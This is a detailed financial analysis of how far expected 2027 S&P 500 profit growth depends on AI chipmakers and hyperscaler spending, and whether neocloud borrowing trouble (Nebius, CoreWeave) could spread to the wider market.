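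By early December, all the strategists cited in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) expected the S&P 500 to rise in 2027, with year-end targets from 7,800 to 9,000, or 7% to 23% above the 4 December close. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because few people have ever predicted one-year moves consistently, as Ro notes, and because a bullish consensus is what first worried Altmann. Ro also sensed reluctance in many of the strategists' notes, because rising profit forecasts and falling valuations point in opposite directions. Bank of America, with the lowest target, openly questioned how long the AI investment cycle would last.

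### Barclays' advice and Altmann's worry

Rajadhyaksha's team recommended holding more shares than bonds and buying selectively while AI shares were down. They preferred established hyperscalers, profitable chipmakers, and companies that already earn money from AI and can pay for its development themselves. They were wary of businesses that need "uninterrupted access to external capital", whose cash flow lies far in the future, or whose data centers still lack power and permits.

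The companies to avoid on that list closely resemble the neoclouds. The bank's optimists thus accept much of what Altmann said about weak borrowers, and Krishna's team acknowledged that greater use of outside financing had increased the short-term risks. Continuum Economics also warned that AI companies dependent on outside finance could struggle more than the big cloud companies, especially by 2027. Deutsche Bank forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 9,000, while its credit team advised clients to hold less debt than usual from chipmakers and neoclouds, according to EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027 Amid AI Investment* (2026).

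Buying only companies that fund themselves does not fully address Altmann's worry. It protects an investor from a neocloud's default, but not from the effects of the chip orders the neocloud would then cancel. Rajadhyaksha's team also offered some protection against those cancellations. It told investors who still doubted AI to hold shares in healthcare companies, cheaper and financially stronger American companies, and European companies, and it told everyone to hold some shares outside technology.

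## How far S&P 500 profit growth depends on AI

Altmann's 75% is the share of next year's S&P 500 profit growth expected to come from AI companies. Investors can't work out from that share alone how fast those companies must grow to supply it, or how much lower index profit would be if they fell short.

### The arithmetic behind the 75%

A group's share of earnings growth is the change in its profit divided by the change in the profit of the whole index:

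share of growth = change in the group's profit ÷ change in the index's profit

Barclays' equity strategists expect S&P 500 EPS to rise from $377 in 2026 to $434 in 2027, an increase of $57. Three-quarters of that is about $43, which leaves about $14 for every other company in the index.

Turning these amounts into growth rates requires an assumption about what AI companies earn now. Suppose they earn 35% of 2026 profit, or about $132. Their profit then grows about 32% in 2027, while everyone else's grows about 6%. AI companies finish the year with some 40% of index profit, far below their 75% share of the growth, because the other companies start with much larger profits. Other starting assumptions give these results:

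| AI companies' share of 2026 profit | Growth in AI companies' profit | Growth in all other profit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 5% |
| 35% | 32% | 6% |
| 45% | 25% | 7% |

The assumption matters a lot for AI companies but very little for others. Altmann's estimate implies slow growth outside the AI ecosystem however he defines it. Jefferies was more optimistic in August, when its forecasts, as reported by Times of Oman, implied growth of about 9% outside AI in 2027.

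A group's share of profit growth can also exceed 100% if profits elsewhere fall. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects profits to grow 11%, while the brokerage Raymond James expects 23%, according to the Taiwanese news report *華爾街警告AI資本支出觸頂 美股企業獲利成長2027年恐腰斬* (吳, 2026). Starting from $377, growth of 11% adds only about $41. If AI companies still added $43, their share would be 103%, and other companies' profits would fall by about $1. Growth of 23% adds $87, and the same $43 would be 49% of it. AI companies earn the same amount in both cases, so a high share can reflect weakness in the rest of the index as much as strength in AI.

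The data company LSEG projected that Micron and Nvidia would supply nearly 35% of S&P 500 profit growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026). LSEG expected profits to grow 30.7%, with Micron alone contributing 5.79 percentage points. FactSet, another data company, expected growth of 29.0%, or 20.0% without the two chipmakers.

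If the two chipmakers earned 6% of index profit a year earlier, they contributed 10.2 of the 29 percentage points of growth. The other companies earned the remaining 94% and grew their profit by 20%, which contributed 18.8 points. The chipmakers' contribution is 35% of FactSet's total, which agrees with LSEG's figure. Subtracting 20 from 29 slightly understates their contribution, because the 20% growth rate is calculated from a previous-year total that excludes their profit.

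FactSet also expected profits to grow 27.7% at the 493 companies outside the "Magnificent Seven": Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. The 493 include Micron, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that growth had spread well beyond AI. If the 493 earned three-quarters of index profit a year earlier, Micron alone supplied nearly eight of their 27.7 percentage points of growth.

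S&P 500 profits grow 20% even without the index's two leading chipmakers, so profit growth doesn't depend on those companies alone. Altmann's estimate implies that profits at companies outside AI would grow 5% to 7% in 2027, a steep slowdown from that 20%.

### Reconciling Barclays' figures

In October 2026, Barclays studied how much the S&P 500 depends on chips. Semiconductors and technology hardware made up 29% of the index by market value, according to 李's Chinese summary. Analysts expected them to supply about 43% of profit growth in 2026 and about 70% in 2027. The November note added capital goods to the group and put it at 32% of the index and 73% of expected 2027 profit growth.

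The two notes' figures are consistent with each other, but they are too far apart in time to isolate capital goods by subtracting one set from the other. Chip shares fell sharply between the notes, which reduced their weight in the index, and analysts may also have changed their forecasts. Subtraction would suggest that capital goods make up 3% of the index and supply 3% of its growth.

In mid-November, Krishna's team at Barclays wrote that semiconductors and hardware would supply at least 50% of profit growth in both 2027 and 2028, according to 东方财富网. The 50% is probably a minimum covering both years, with about 70% in 2027 and 50% in 2028, rather than a retreat from October's 70%. 金融界 gives 50% for 2028. If the share for 2027 were also only 50%, capital goods would have to supply the other 23% of that year's growth, or $13 of EPS, which is implausibly large for makers of machinery, aircraft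 and electrical equipment.

The October study also helps interpret Rijo's paraphrase of Altmann, "two-thirds from semiconductors alone", which could mean two-thirds of all growth or two-thirds of AI's 75% share, which is half of all growth. To reach the study's 70%, hardware companies would need to add only a few percentage points under the first reading but a fifth of all growth under the second. The first reading is more plausible. It leaves only about five points of Altmann's 75% for the rest of the AI ecosystem, so the hyperscalers would contribute little to growth even though they are among the most profitable companies in the world.

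The October study has its own 75% figure, which is the approximate share of upward revisions to 2027 profit forecasts that came from semiconductors and hardware. Their share for 2026 was about 40%. A revision is a change in analysts' forecast for a given year, while growth compares one year's profit with the previous year's. If analysts predicted in January that a company would earn $11 in 2027, and still predict $11 in October, the revision is zero. If the company earns $10 in 2026, its forecast growth for 2027 is 10%. Speaking in conversation, Altmann may have rounded up the study's 70% for growth, or he may have had the revisions figure in mind.

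The same confusion has mattered much more in other people's work. In May 2026, *S&P 500 Other Than AI Infrastructure Is Growing at 0%* (Phillips, 2026) reported a calculation by Lance Roberts, chief investment strategist at RIA Advisors, of how much analysts had changed their 2027 forecasts since the start of the year. The zero in the alarming headline means that, outside AI infrastructure and energy, analysts had on balance left those forecasts unchanged. They could still have expected healthy growth. Analysts often start too high and cut their forecasts as the year approaches, so an unchanged forecast is, if anything, mildly good news.

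Barclays' more useful warning is its forecast that semiconductors and hardware will supply 70% of profit growth in 2027, up from 43% in 2026. The share rises mainly because other companies contribute less. Raymond James expects profits to grow 28% in 2026, or about $82 per share on Barclays' EPS figure. Semiconductors and hardware supply $35 of that, and other companies supply $47. In 2027, semiconductors and hardware supply $40 and other companies only $17. If profits grow 36% in 2026, as Goldman expects, other companies' contribution falls more steeply, from $57 to $17.

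These amounts are approximate because they combine forecasts from different firms. But in both versions, chip and hardware companies add roughly as much profit in 2027 as in 2026, and their share of profit growth rises because other companies add less. Goldman's estimate that AI investment supplied nearly half of 2026 profit growth is close to Barclays' 43%, which gives Barclays' figure some outside support.

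### What a chip downturn would do to the index

Chip profits have always swung widely. Yardeni (2026) explains in *Semiconductors Are Still Cyclical, But With A Bullish Long-Term Trend* that prices magnify the industry's cycle of shortage and glut. Scarcity widens chipmakers' profit margins, and new supply then takes away their power to raise prices. As his title indicates, Yardeni is optimistic about the industry in the long run, but a long-run trend does little to help forecast a single year.

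To measure how badly analysts have misjudged this cycle, Barclays compared their forecasts on 30 September of each year for the next fiscal year with what companies went on to earn. Over 20 years, forecasts for chipmakers had the largest average error of any sector. The worst overestimates were about 15% to 25%, excluding the global financial crisis and the recovery from it. One came in the early 2010s, when a slump in personal computers left the industry with too many chips, and another in the late 2010s, when tariffs hurt demand.

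The bank used this record to design two stress tests for 2027. In the first, chip profits are 15% below forecast and other companies' profits are unchanged. S&P 500 profits still grow at a double-digit rate, above their long-term trend. In the second, chip profits are 10% below forecast and all other profits 2% below, and growth falls to around the trend.

The size of the damage depends on how much of the index's profit chipmakers earn. A quarter of 2027 profit is a reasonable assumption. It is larger than their share of market value would suggest, because chip shares are cheap relative to earnings: in November Nvidia traded at 13 times expected earnings, while the index traded at about 17 times Barclays' 2027 forecast. On that assumption, and starting from Barclays' $434, the two tests and some harsher cases work out as follows:

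| Shortfall from forecast | 2027 EPS | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $434 | 15.1% |
| Chip profits 15% lower | $418 | 10.8% |
| Chip profits 10% lower, all others 2% lower | $417 | 10.5% |
| Chip profits 25% lower | $407 | 7.9% |
| Chip profits 25% lower, all others 5% lower | $391 | 3.6% |

Barclays' two tests produce almost the same result. The second spreads the damage to other companies but assumes a milder chip downturn, and the two changes nearly cancel out. It is therefore odd that 李's summary puts one result comfortably above trend and the other close to it. Barclays may have started the second test from a lower forecast, or the summary may exaggerate a small difference. Either way, the second test is too mild to show what would happen if a chip slump really spread.

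金融界 reports that in the first test, profits would still grow 14.6% if chip profits were 15% below forecast. That result can't be based on Barclays' EPS forecast of $434. Growth of 14.6% would take EPS from $377 to $432, only $2 below the forecast. If a 15% shortfall in chip profits lowers the index's EPS by just $2, chipmakers must contribute about $13 of EPS, or 3% of the total. But if they account for two-thirds of the growth, they would add $38 in 2027 alone.

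Barclays must have applied the test to a higher forecast, and simple algebra gives an idea of how high. If chipmakers earn a quarter of profit, a 15% shortfall reduces the index's profit by 3.75%, so growth before the shortfall must have been about 19%:

1.146 ÷ (1 − 0.15 × 0.25) ≈ 1.19

If chipmakers earn 20% or 30% of profit, the inferred base forecast for profit growth is about 18% or 20%. The bank probably used the total of analysts' forecasts for individual companies, which is often higher than strategists' forecasts for the index. One problem with this explanation is that Rajadhyaksha put the Wall Street consensus for 2027 at 15%, according to MarketWatch. But "consensus" can refer to several different averages, and Raymond James's 23% shows that forecasts of around 20% were not unusual.

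An investor who relies on Barclays' forecast should therefore expect about 11% growth after such a shortfall, rather than 14.6%. The bank's conclusion still holds, since 11% is double-digit growth, but there is less room for anything else to go wrong. Whether 14.6% is "above trend" depends on which average is used as the trend. 吳 gives an average of 14.8% for 1989 to 2024, so Barclays must be using a lower one.

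The tests are also mild in other ways. A 15% shortfall is at the milder end of the bad years in Barclays' own record. Chipmakers' profit margins are now unusually high, so they have further to fall. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $40 to make. A 9% price cut would reduce the profit from $60 to $51, a 15% decline. A 15% price cut would reduce it to $45, a 25% decline.

Goldman's Ben Snider shares this concern, 吳 reported in September. Snider thinks the recent jump in chip margins has made the whole index vulnerable to falling chip prices, which could result from weaker AI investment, more supply or better technology. In Goldman's adverse case, S&P 500 profits are about 10% lower. If that means 10% below Goldman's forecast, the result is similar to the last line of the table, and nearly all of AI's expected contribution to 2027 growth disappears. If it means 10% below the previous year's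 profits, the outcome would be much worse.

Barclays' first test leaves other companies' profits unchanged, which is more realistic for some causes of a downturn than others. If new factories push chip prices down, hyperscalers pay less, and their savings offset part of the chipmakers' loss over the following years. If hyperscalers stop ordering because AI isn't earning enough, makers of servers, cooling systems and electrical equipment lose business too. The test suits a downturn caused by new factories, but investors in the autumn of 2026 were more worried that hyperscalers would stop ordering.

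### Why spending has to keep accelerating

A chip downturn can happen without hyperscalers cutting their spending. Even rising AI capex can hurt profit growth because of how companies account for it.

James Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, called the gap between suppliers' immediate profits and buyers' delayed costs "the profits magic of capital spending booms". In *Investment perspectives*, Bedingfield connects the remark to an equation named after the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In its usual form, total profits equal investment plus spending by business owners, the government deficit and the trade surplus, minus workers' saving. Investment raises profits because one company's investment is another's revenue. The equation describes a whole economy, so it can't be used to identify which companies will earn the profits.

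Extending the earlier example, in which a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of five-year chips and the chipmaker keeps 60% of the price as profit, shows what happens next. The table gives their combined profit in billions of dollars, before any revenue that the chips earn, for three paths of spending:

| Year | Spending stays at $100 billion | Spending rises by $50 billion a year | Spending rises by 50% a year |
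|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| 2 | +20 | +40 | +40 |
| 3 | 0 | +30 | +40 |
| 4 | −20 | +10 | +40 |
| 5 | −40 | −20 | +40 |

With flat spending, the gain turns into a loss in the fourth year, when depreciation overtakes the chipmaker's profit. In the middle column, the hyperscaler triples its spending to $300 billion by the fifth year, and the chipmaker's profit also triples, to $180 billion. But depreciation on five years of purchases has reached $200 billion, so there is a loss even though spending is still rising, because it is no longer accelerating.

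Spending growth of 50% a year avoids the decline, but by the fifth year the hyperscaler is spending more than $500 billion to keep the combined boost to profits at $40 billion. A constant boost adds nothing to profit growth after the first year. The hyperscaler's depreciation offsets most of the chipmaker's gain, which may be why Barclays expects so much of the index's growth to come from chipmakers and so little from their largest customers.

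If spending stays flat, the chips must earn $20 billion in the second year, rising to $80 billion in the fifth, after running costs such as electricity and staff, to hold combined profit at $40 billion. If those costs take 40% of revenue, the hyperscaler needs about $133 billion of revenue in the fifth year. Keeping combined profit from falling below zero that year would take half as much revenue.

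Growth in hyperscalers' cloud revenue could cover much of the depreciation added by their capital spending. Four of them spent $165 billion on capex in the second quarter of 2026, or $660 billion at an annual rate. If they held spending there and depreciated everything over five years, each further year would add as much as $132 billion to their annual costs. The cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon was about $139 billion higher at an annual rate than a year earlier. If running costs take 40% of that, the remaining $83 billion would cover a little over 60% of the extra depreciation.

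This comparison makes the hyperscalers' spending look somewhat worse than it is. Part of their capex buys buildings that last for decades, and Meta, the fourth company, earns its return through advertising, which the cloud figures leave out. So the optimists are right that customers are already paying for much of the build-out. But cloud revenue has to keep growing about this fast for several more years, even if the hyperscalers never raise their capex again.

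Depreciation also starts later than the simple example suggests. Companies do not depreciate chips until they put them into service, which can take six to 18 months, according to *Red Teaming The AI Investment Thesis*, an investment newsletter by rockandturner. Until then they record the chips as construction in progress, which does not affect reported profit. With a one-year delay and flat spending, the combined figure starts at +60 instead of +40 and does not reach −40 until the sixth year. The delay makes profits look better during the boom, so investors who value companies on current profits will be more surprised when the boom fades.

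How long companies assume their chips will last also matters. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable* (2026) projects $650 billion of capex for 2026, up from $175 billion in 2023. If chips produce most of their economic return in the first three years, only about $215 billion of the 2026 total is a net addition to capital. The other $435 billion makes up for the value that existing equipment loses.

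In the flat-spending example, a three-year life lowers the combined figure to about +27 in the first year, −7 in the second and −40 in the third. A longer life only postpones the decline, because annual depreciation eventually equals annual spending either way. A hyperscaler that assumes too long a life reports higher profits now but will have to write off the remaining value when the chips become obsolete.

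One important reason the S&P 500 may suffer less than the example suggests is that it includes Nvidia and Micron but not all of their customers. When a private AI laboratory or a foreign company buys American chips, the index's earnings include the chipmaker's profit but not the buyer's depreciation. Chipmakers earned 69% of their revenue abroad over the past three years, according to 金融界. That figure overstates how many of the final customers are foreign, because Asian manufacturers buy chips for servers that they then sell to American companies. The effect is reversed when a hyperscaler buys memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, because the depreciation reduces the index's earnings while the profit goes to a South Korean company.

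Goldman's forecasts fit the accounting well. Between September and November it raised its estimate of global AI investment in 2027 from about $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion, but kept its forecast for American profit growth that year at 11%. It had also raised its investment estimate for 2026, so some of the extra profit would arrive a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that the bank expects the year-on-year increase in AI investment, relative to GDP, to be largest in the first half of 2027. Spending would keep rising after that, but it would add less to chipmakers' profit growth while depreciation on earlier purchases increased.

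Raymond James expects similar timing, with S&P 500 profit growth slowing more noticeably after the first quarter of 2027. Its strategist Tavis McCourt attributes the slowdown mainly to comparison with an exceptionally strong 2026. Barclays expects hyperscalers to do 55% of their 2027 spending in the second half, which suggests a later peak. If Goldman and Raymond James are right, the index could still earn Barclays' $434 for the year, but quarterly growth would already be weakening by the time investors began to value shares on 2028 profits.

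## Whether the neoclouds' borrowing trouble spreads

Altmann's warning about the S&P 500 holds only if a neocloud that runs out of money also harms companies with much stronger finances.

### How a neocloud pays for a data center

A neocloud usually starts with a customer's contract. In March 2026 Nebius agreed to supply Meta with data center capacity for up to $27 billion, according to Reuters' *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise* (2026). Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips, but the neocloud can't bill the customer until the equipment works. Another neocloud, Nscale, had signed contracts worth $103.4 billion by October, most of them for halls not yet running, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), a guide to these companies.

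Until the neocloud bills its customers, it has to find the money elsewhere. Customers sometimes advance part of it. Nebius told its shareholders in August that about 70% of its second-quarter deals included prepayments, which covered 50% to 60% of the related capital spending, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026). Investors supply some of the rest. In March Nebius raised $4.34 billion from convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, and $2 billion by selling warrants, or rights to buy its shares, to Nvidia. An executive then called the company "well-funded" for a year in which it planned to spend $16 billion to $20 billion.

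Once chips are running, a neocloud can borrow against them fairly cheaply. Nebius did this for the first time in 2026, with a $775 million loan. The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group Secures 775 Million Debt Facility for AI Cloud Infrastructure* explains that the lenders rely mainly on the pledged chips, the customer's contract and the cash from that one project, and much less on Nebius itself. The loan runs until October 2030 at an interest rate 2.50 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, according to Converge Digest. Nebius reported that lenders had offered significantly more than it wanted.

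High-yield or "junk" bonds, which are rated below investment grade because default is more likely, pay for much of what such loans don't cover. In June CoreWeave (2026) sold $1.25 billion of them at 9.625% interest and another €2 billion at 8.5%, all due in July 2032. The bonds are unsecured, so if CoreWeave went bankrupt, lenders with a claim on particular chips would collect from those chips before the bondholders did.

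In *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, a newsletter, Rike and Buchanan (2026) wrote that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carried 7% interest, a rate they attributed to customers with top credit ratings. The 96% looks too high, because the June bonds alone made up about a tenth of the debt. But 7% is a good estimate of the average rate, because CoreWeave's second-quarter net interest expense, annualized, was 7.2% of its debt on 30 June.

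### Nebius's 364-day loan

On 17 October 2026 Nebius signed a $3.5 billion loan agreement with Citi. It is a bridge loan, meaning a short loan that the borrower expects to replace with a longer one. Reuters' *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth* (2026) set the announcement against the selling of AI shares a week earlier, after CoreWeave's bonds had dropped sharply. A bridge loan normally helps a company build in this way:

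1. The company draws on the loan to order chips and prepare a site, before its customer has paid for most of the work.
2. The chips start running and the customer starts paying.
3. The company uses the chips and the customer's payments as collateral for a loan of several years, or it sells bonds.
4. It repays the bridge loan with that money and can take out another one for the next site.

If long-term lenders stop lending, the third step fails. By 16 October 2027, Nebius would have to repay Citi whatever it had drawn, using cash meant for the next site. Construction would probably stop well before then, because managers who doubt they can replace the loan have good reason to stop ordering chips months earlier. They would also have little left to offer another lender, because the loan gives Citi a claim on substantially all the assets of the three borrowing companies, with some exceptions,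 according to *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which takes the terms from Nebius's filings. Nebius also has to keep a minimum amount of cash or similar assets.

The construction at risk is worth more than the loan. If customers prepay 55% of a project's cost, borrowing has to cover only the other 45%, so a $3.5 billion loan could support nearly $8 billion of construction.

Citi also charges Nebius more interest the longer it takes to repay. The rate starts at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR and rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days, up to 3.50 points. These increases put far less pressure on the company than the deadline does, because they would add only about $13 million, or less than 0.4% of the loan, even if Nebius drew the full amount on the first day and repaid it on the last.

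Nebius told shareholders on 12 November that it might repay Citi from customer prepayments, new debt, its own cash or a sale of shares. Two weeks later it had still not announced a replacement loan, and Sean thinks neocloud finance is stuck for lack of long-term loans. Nebius wasn't in distress, though. The Citi loan's starting rate was only a quarter of a point above that of its four-year loan. Its shares fell 7.3% on the day of the announcement but were still up 90% for the year, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026), so it could have raised money from shareholders. Lenders were still willing to fund a neocloud if the loan was short and secured on nearly everything the company owned.

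### CoreWeave's bonds and the halt in new deals

CoreWeave's bondholders were much more worried. The dollar bonds yielded 9.675% when CoreWeave issued them in June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), although the company's terms imply 9.625%. Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that the yield passed 15% on 14 October. At that yield the bonds were worth about 80 cents on the dollar, so anyone who bought them in June had lost about a fifth of their money.

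Rising interest rates explain only a little of this. A high inflation figure on the morning of 14 October briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%, but it had fallen back by the evening. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% that day, the most in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's bond yielded somewhat more than that in June, and over six percentage points more by October.

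CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. Its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $2.575 billion, but a quarter of that went to net interest, and the company lost $626 million. It could still draw $10 billion from existing credit lines, so it did not need to sell bonds immediately. The higher yield would make its next round of building more expensive, since each $1 billion borrowed at 15% would cost $54 million a year more than it would have in June. Some investors were more concerned about how much CoreWeave would borrow over the next 18 months than about its credit quality suddenly declining. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

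New junk-bond deals for AI companies stopped after the end of September. On 25 October, Second Order by TKN described the market as shut, with trading desks waiting for the midterm elections in early November. Neoclouds turned to other sources of funding. Crusoe borrowed against its gas generators, and lenders raised the yield on a $5 billion loan for the startup Volta Infrastructure above the 11% they had first discussed. Borrowing did not get easier after the elections. CoreWeave's yield passed 16% on 6 November, and CNBC linked the latest rise to new political obstacles to data centers, according to Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*.

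### Fewer chip orders

A neocloud would affect the S&P 500 most directly by failing to pay for chips it had ordered. Firmus, an Australian data center operator in which Nvidia has invested, called off a planned public share sale in October. It then had to pay up to $550 million in advance by December for chips for a single site in Indonesia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the problem on 22 October. 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)获花旗35亿美元贷款 黄仁勋口中的AI云扩产“钱荒”迎来转机* (2026) reports that he said demand for neoclouds was enormous but they lacked the working capital to grow, because AI companies wanted much more money than investors had to offer. He expected the shortage to end. Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so Huang has good reason to praise their prospects, which makes his admission that a lack of money was holding them back more persuasive than his optimism. The admission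 implies that Nvidia would have sold them more chips if they could have borrowed more.

The damage to the index would be modest, though, if it stopped there. Even the top of Nebius's spending plan for 2026 is about an eighth of what four hyperscalers spent in the second quarter alone. Suppose neoclouds buy 10% of the chips that American chipmakers sell, and half of those orders disappear. Chipmakers lose 5% of their sales and perhaps 8% of their profit, since many of their costs don't fall. If they earn a quarter of S&P 500 profit, the index's profit growth in 2027 drops from Barclays' 15% to about 13%. While chips are scarce, other customers would probably buy many of the chips from canceled orders. The hyperscalers would also have to cut spending to cause a loss as large as those in Barclays' stress tests.

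### Hyperscalers' leases and guarantees

Leases tie hyperscalers to weaker companies. A developer can borrow more cheaply to build a data center if a large technology company has promised to rent it. Some hyperscalers also guarantee other companies' rent. Google does this for Fluidstack, a neocloud, so that the landlords can raise money to build. If Fluidstack failed, Google would have to meet its guarantee.

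Meta's data center venture in Louisiana shows how large such promises can be. Meta owns only 20% of it, but has committed to about $12.3 billion of initial lease payments, starting in 2029. It has also guaranteed the buildings' value when it leaves, up to a threshold of about $28 billion that declines over time. Meta put its maximum possible loss, including its investment and future funding, at $46 billion on 30 June. Most of this isn't current debt, and Meta would lose the whole amount only if the buildings became worthless. But that would be most likely if demand for AI computing collapsed, which would also reduce what Meta earns from its other data centers.

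The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Developers often borrow through separate companies that hyperscalers support with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees. This makes it harder for lenders to work out how much a hyperscaler might have to pay, and on whose behalf.

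In the autumn, investors sold data center bonds even where the tenant was a large technology company. The average price of a junk-rated data center bond dropped from $101 in June to nearly $95 in mid-October. A tenant typically starts paying rent only when the building is ready, and a developer that can't raise the last of the construction money may never finish. So even a tenant that can easily pay the rent does little to protect bondholders during construction.

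When a neocloud fails, a hyperscaler's lease guarantee moves the loss to a company that can afford it, which contains the damage. But a hyperscaler that needs less computing power still has to pay rent on buildings it doesn't want. The second case is more serious, and it would result from a fall in demand rather than a neocloud's bankruptcy.

### Chipmakers that finance their customers

Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of Nebius warrants made it an investor in a company that buys its chips, which is the circular financing that Eisman criticizes. A simplified example shows the danger. Suppose a chipmaker invests $2 billion in a customer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $800 million to make, the chipmaker reports a profit of $1.2 billion. If the customer then fails and the investment becomes worthless, the chipmaker writes off $2 billion. Overall, it has lost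 the $800 million cost of chips that it in effect gave away, but it reported a profit to shareholders before it reported the loss.

Nebius also raised twice as much from convertible bonds that March, so Nvidia wasn't its only source of money. Nvidia could easily absorb a $2 billion loss. Bond investors see a large difference in default risk between the two ends of the supply chain. In early November, according to Owen, insuring against a default by CoreWeave cost about eight times as much as insuring against one by Nvidia, although the price was rising even for the strongest companies.

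Guarantees are harder to judge because the chipmaker pays nothing unless the customer gets into trouble. TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, has a $6.5 billion lease in Texas backed by AMD's credit. Despite that support, nobody had provided the money to build the hall by the end of October, according to Second Order by TKN. If AMD did have to pay, other neoclouds would probably be failing and its own sales falling at the same time. Supplier finance would therefore worsen a chip downturn once it had begun, but the amounts known so far are too small to start one.

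### Losses at lenders and insurers

Ten banks took part in Nebius's $775 million loan, so the average share was less than $80 million. A default would not endanger any of them. Citi's $3.5 billion loan is much more concentrated, but Citi has first claim on Nebius's assets and the loan lasts only a year.

CoreWeave owes about ten times as much. If it defaulted and its lenders recovered half of their money, they would lose about $18 billion. That would be painful, but it is far less than the market value that companies in the Nasdaq index lost in one week of November. They lost more than $4 trillion, and the effect on other markets was limited.

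Lenders' losses depend heavily on what used chips are worth. The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in the newsletter *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). If a neocloud repays a loan for the chip evenly over five years, it still owes 60% after two years, when the chip might bring in only 43% of its original rent. A long fixed-price contract protects the lender from this until the contract ends or the customer stops paying. The figures also end a year before the autumn of 2026, when computing power was scarce, so older chips may have held their value better since.

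The debt is also reaching more kinds of investors. Credit analysts now treat AI debt as its own category across several markets, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*. CoreWeave has considered raising investment-grade debt to borrow from insurers. At least one exchange-traded fund, run by F/m Investments, holds CoreWeave's unsecured bonds because the fund tracks an index. Spreading debt widely makes a large loss at any one institution less likely, but more investors may then have to sell other assets when AI bonds fall.

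Neoclouds alone do not owe enough to cause a banking crisis. The hyperscalers' $4 trillion of debts and commitments could do far more damage, but only if lenders lost confidence in companies with some of the most profitable businesses in the world.

### Stronger companies could take over the capacity

Feeley agrees with the optimists that richer companies will buy failed neoclouds' data centers cheaply. He expects the buyers to have investment-grade ratings and their own power supplies. He thinks most of the value will lie in the land and the grid connection, because chips lose value too quickly.

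Elon Musk made a similar prediction on 25 October. He wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and that the more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". His own company, SpaceX, had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, which it could do because it also earns money from satellites and rocket launches. Musk's forecast should be treated with some caution because he would benefit from weaker competitors. But the loan is solid evidence that lenders would still finance chips for a borrower with other income.

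But the buyers would need to find the money. J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that hyperscalers' free cash flow no longer covers their infrastructure spending, and that the build-out could cost about $5 trillion through 2030. It expects investment-grade bonds to finance about $2 trillion of that. A hyperscaler that borrows to rescue a neocloud's site would shift part of the debt burden onto its own balance sheet.

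A takeover also helps chipmakers less than it helps the neocloud's customers, who keep their computing power, and its lenders, who recover some of their money. A hyperscaler that buys a finished data center has less need to build a new one. If it pays $5 billion for a site full of working chips and cancels its own $5 billion project, computing capacity stays the same and the chipmaker loses an order. The chipmaker gains only if the site is unfinished and the buyer fills it with new chips. The counter-case is therefore a strong argument that AI services would continue, but a weaker one that S&P 500 profits would keep growing as fast as Barclays expects. Parekh takes a middle view, expecting companies to finish the build-out more slowly and with more careful financing.

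### How far the trouble had spread by early December

The best record of which borrowers investors had come to distrust is the note that Venu Krishna published at Barclays on 1 December. He described the fall in AI shares as a correction that credit risk had caused, with investors now paying more attention to financing than to demand. According to 金融界's summary, credit spreads had moved as follows, in basis points:

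| Debt | Earlier spread | Spread in the December note |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud junk bonds | under 400 | 530 |
| Investment-grade data center bonds | 213 | 280 |
| Oracle ten-year bonds | just over 200 | nearly 370 |
| Microsoft bonds | not given | only slightly wider |

Oracle's spread rose by more than the neoclouds' average, even though Oracle is a much larger and older company. In mid-October, the average junk bond yielded a little over three percentage points more than ten-year government bonds, and Oracle's premium was later somewhat larger than that. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and junk bonds usually mature sooner, but lenders were clearly treating Oracle as a risky borrower. Barclays calculates that the extra return shareholders demand for holding Oracle also rose, from about 1% to about 4%.

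The 530 basis points for neoclouds covers wide differences between companies. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded roughly 1,000 basis points more than government bonds, so other neoclouds' bonds must have done much better. Convertible bonds did badly too. A group the summary calls HDN, probably hyperscalers, data centers and neoclouds, lost 10.7% in November up to the date of Barclays' data, compared with 5.1% for the wider market. The group's credit spread widened from 611 to 1,091 basis points. The bonds' implied volatility fell from 60.8% to 49.2%, which suggests investors were also paying less for the right to convert them into shares.

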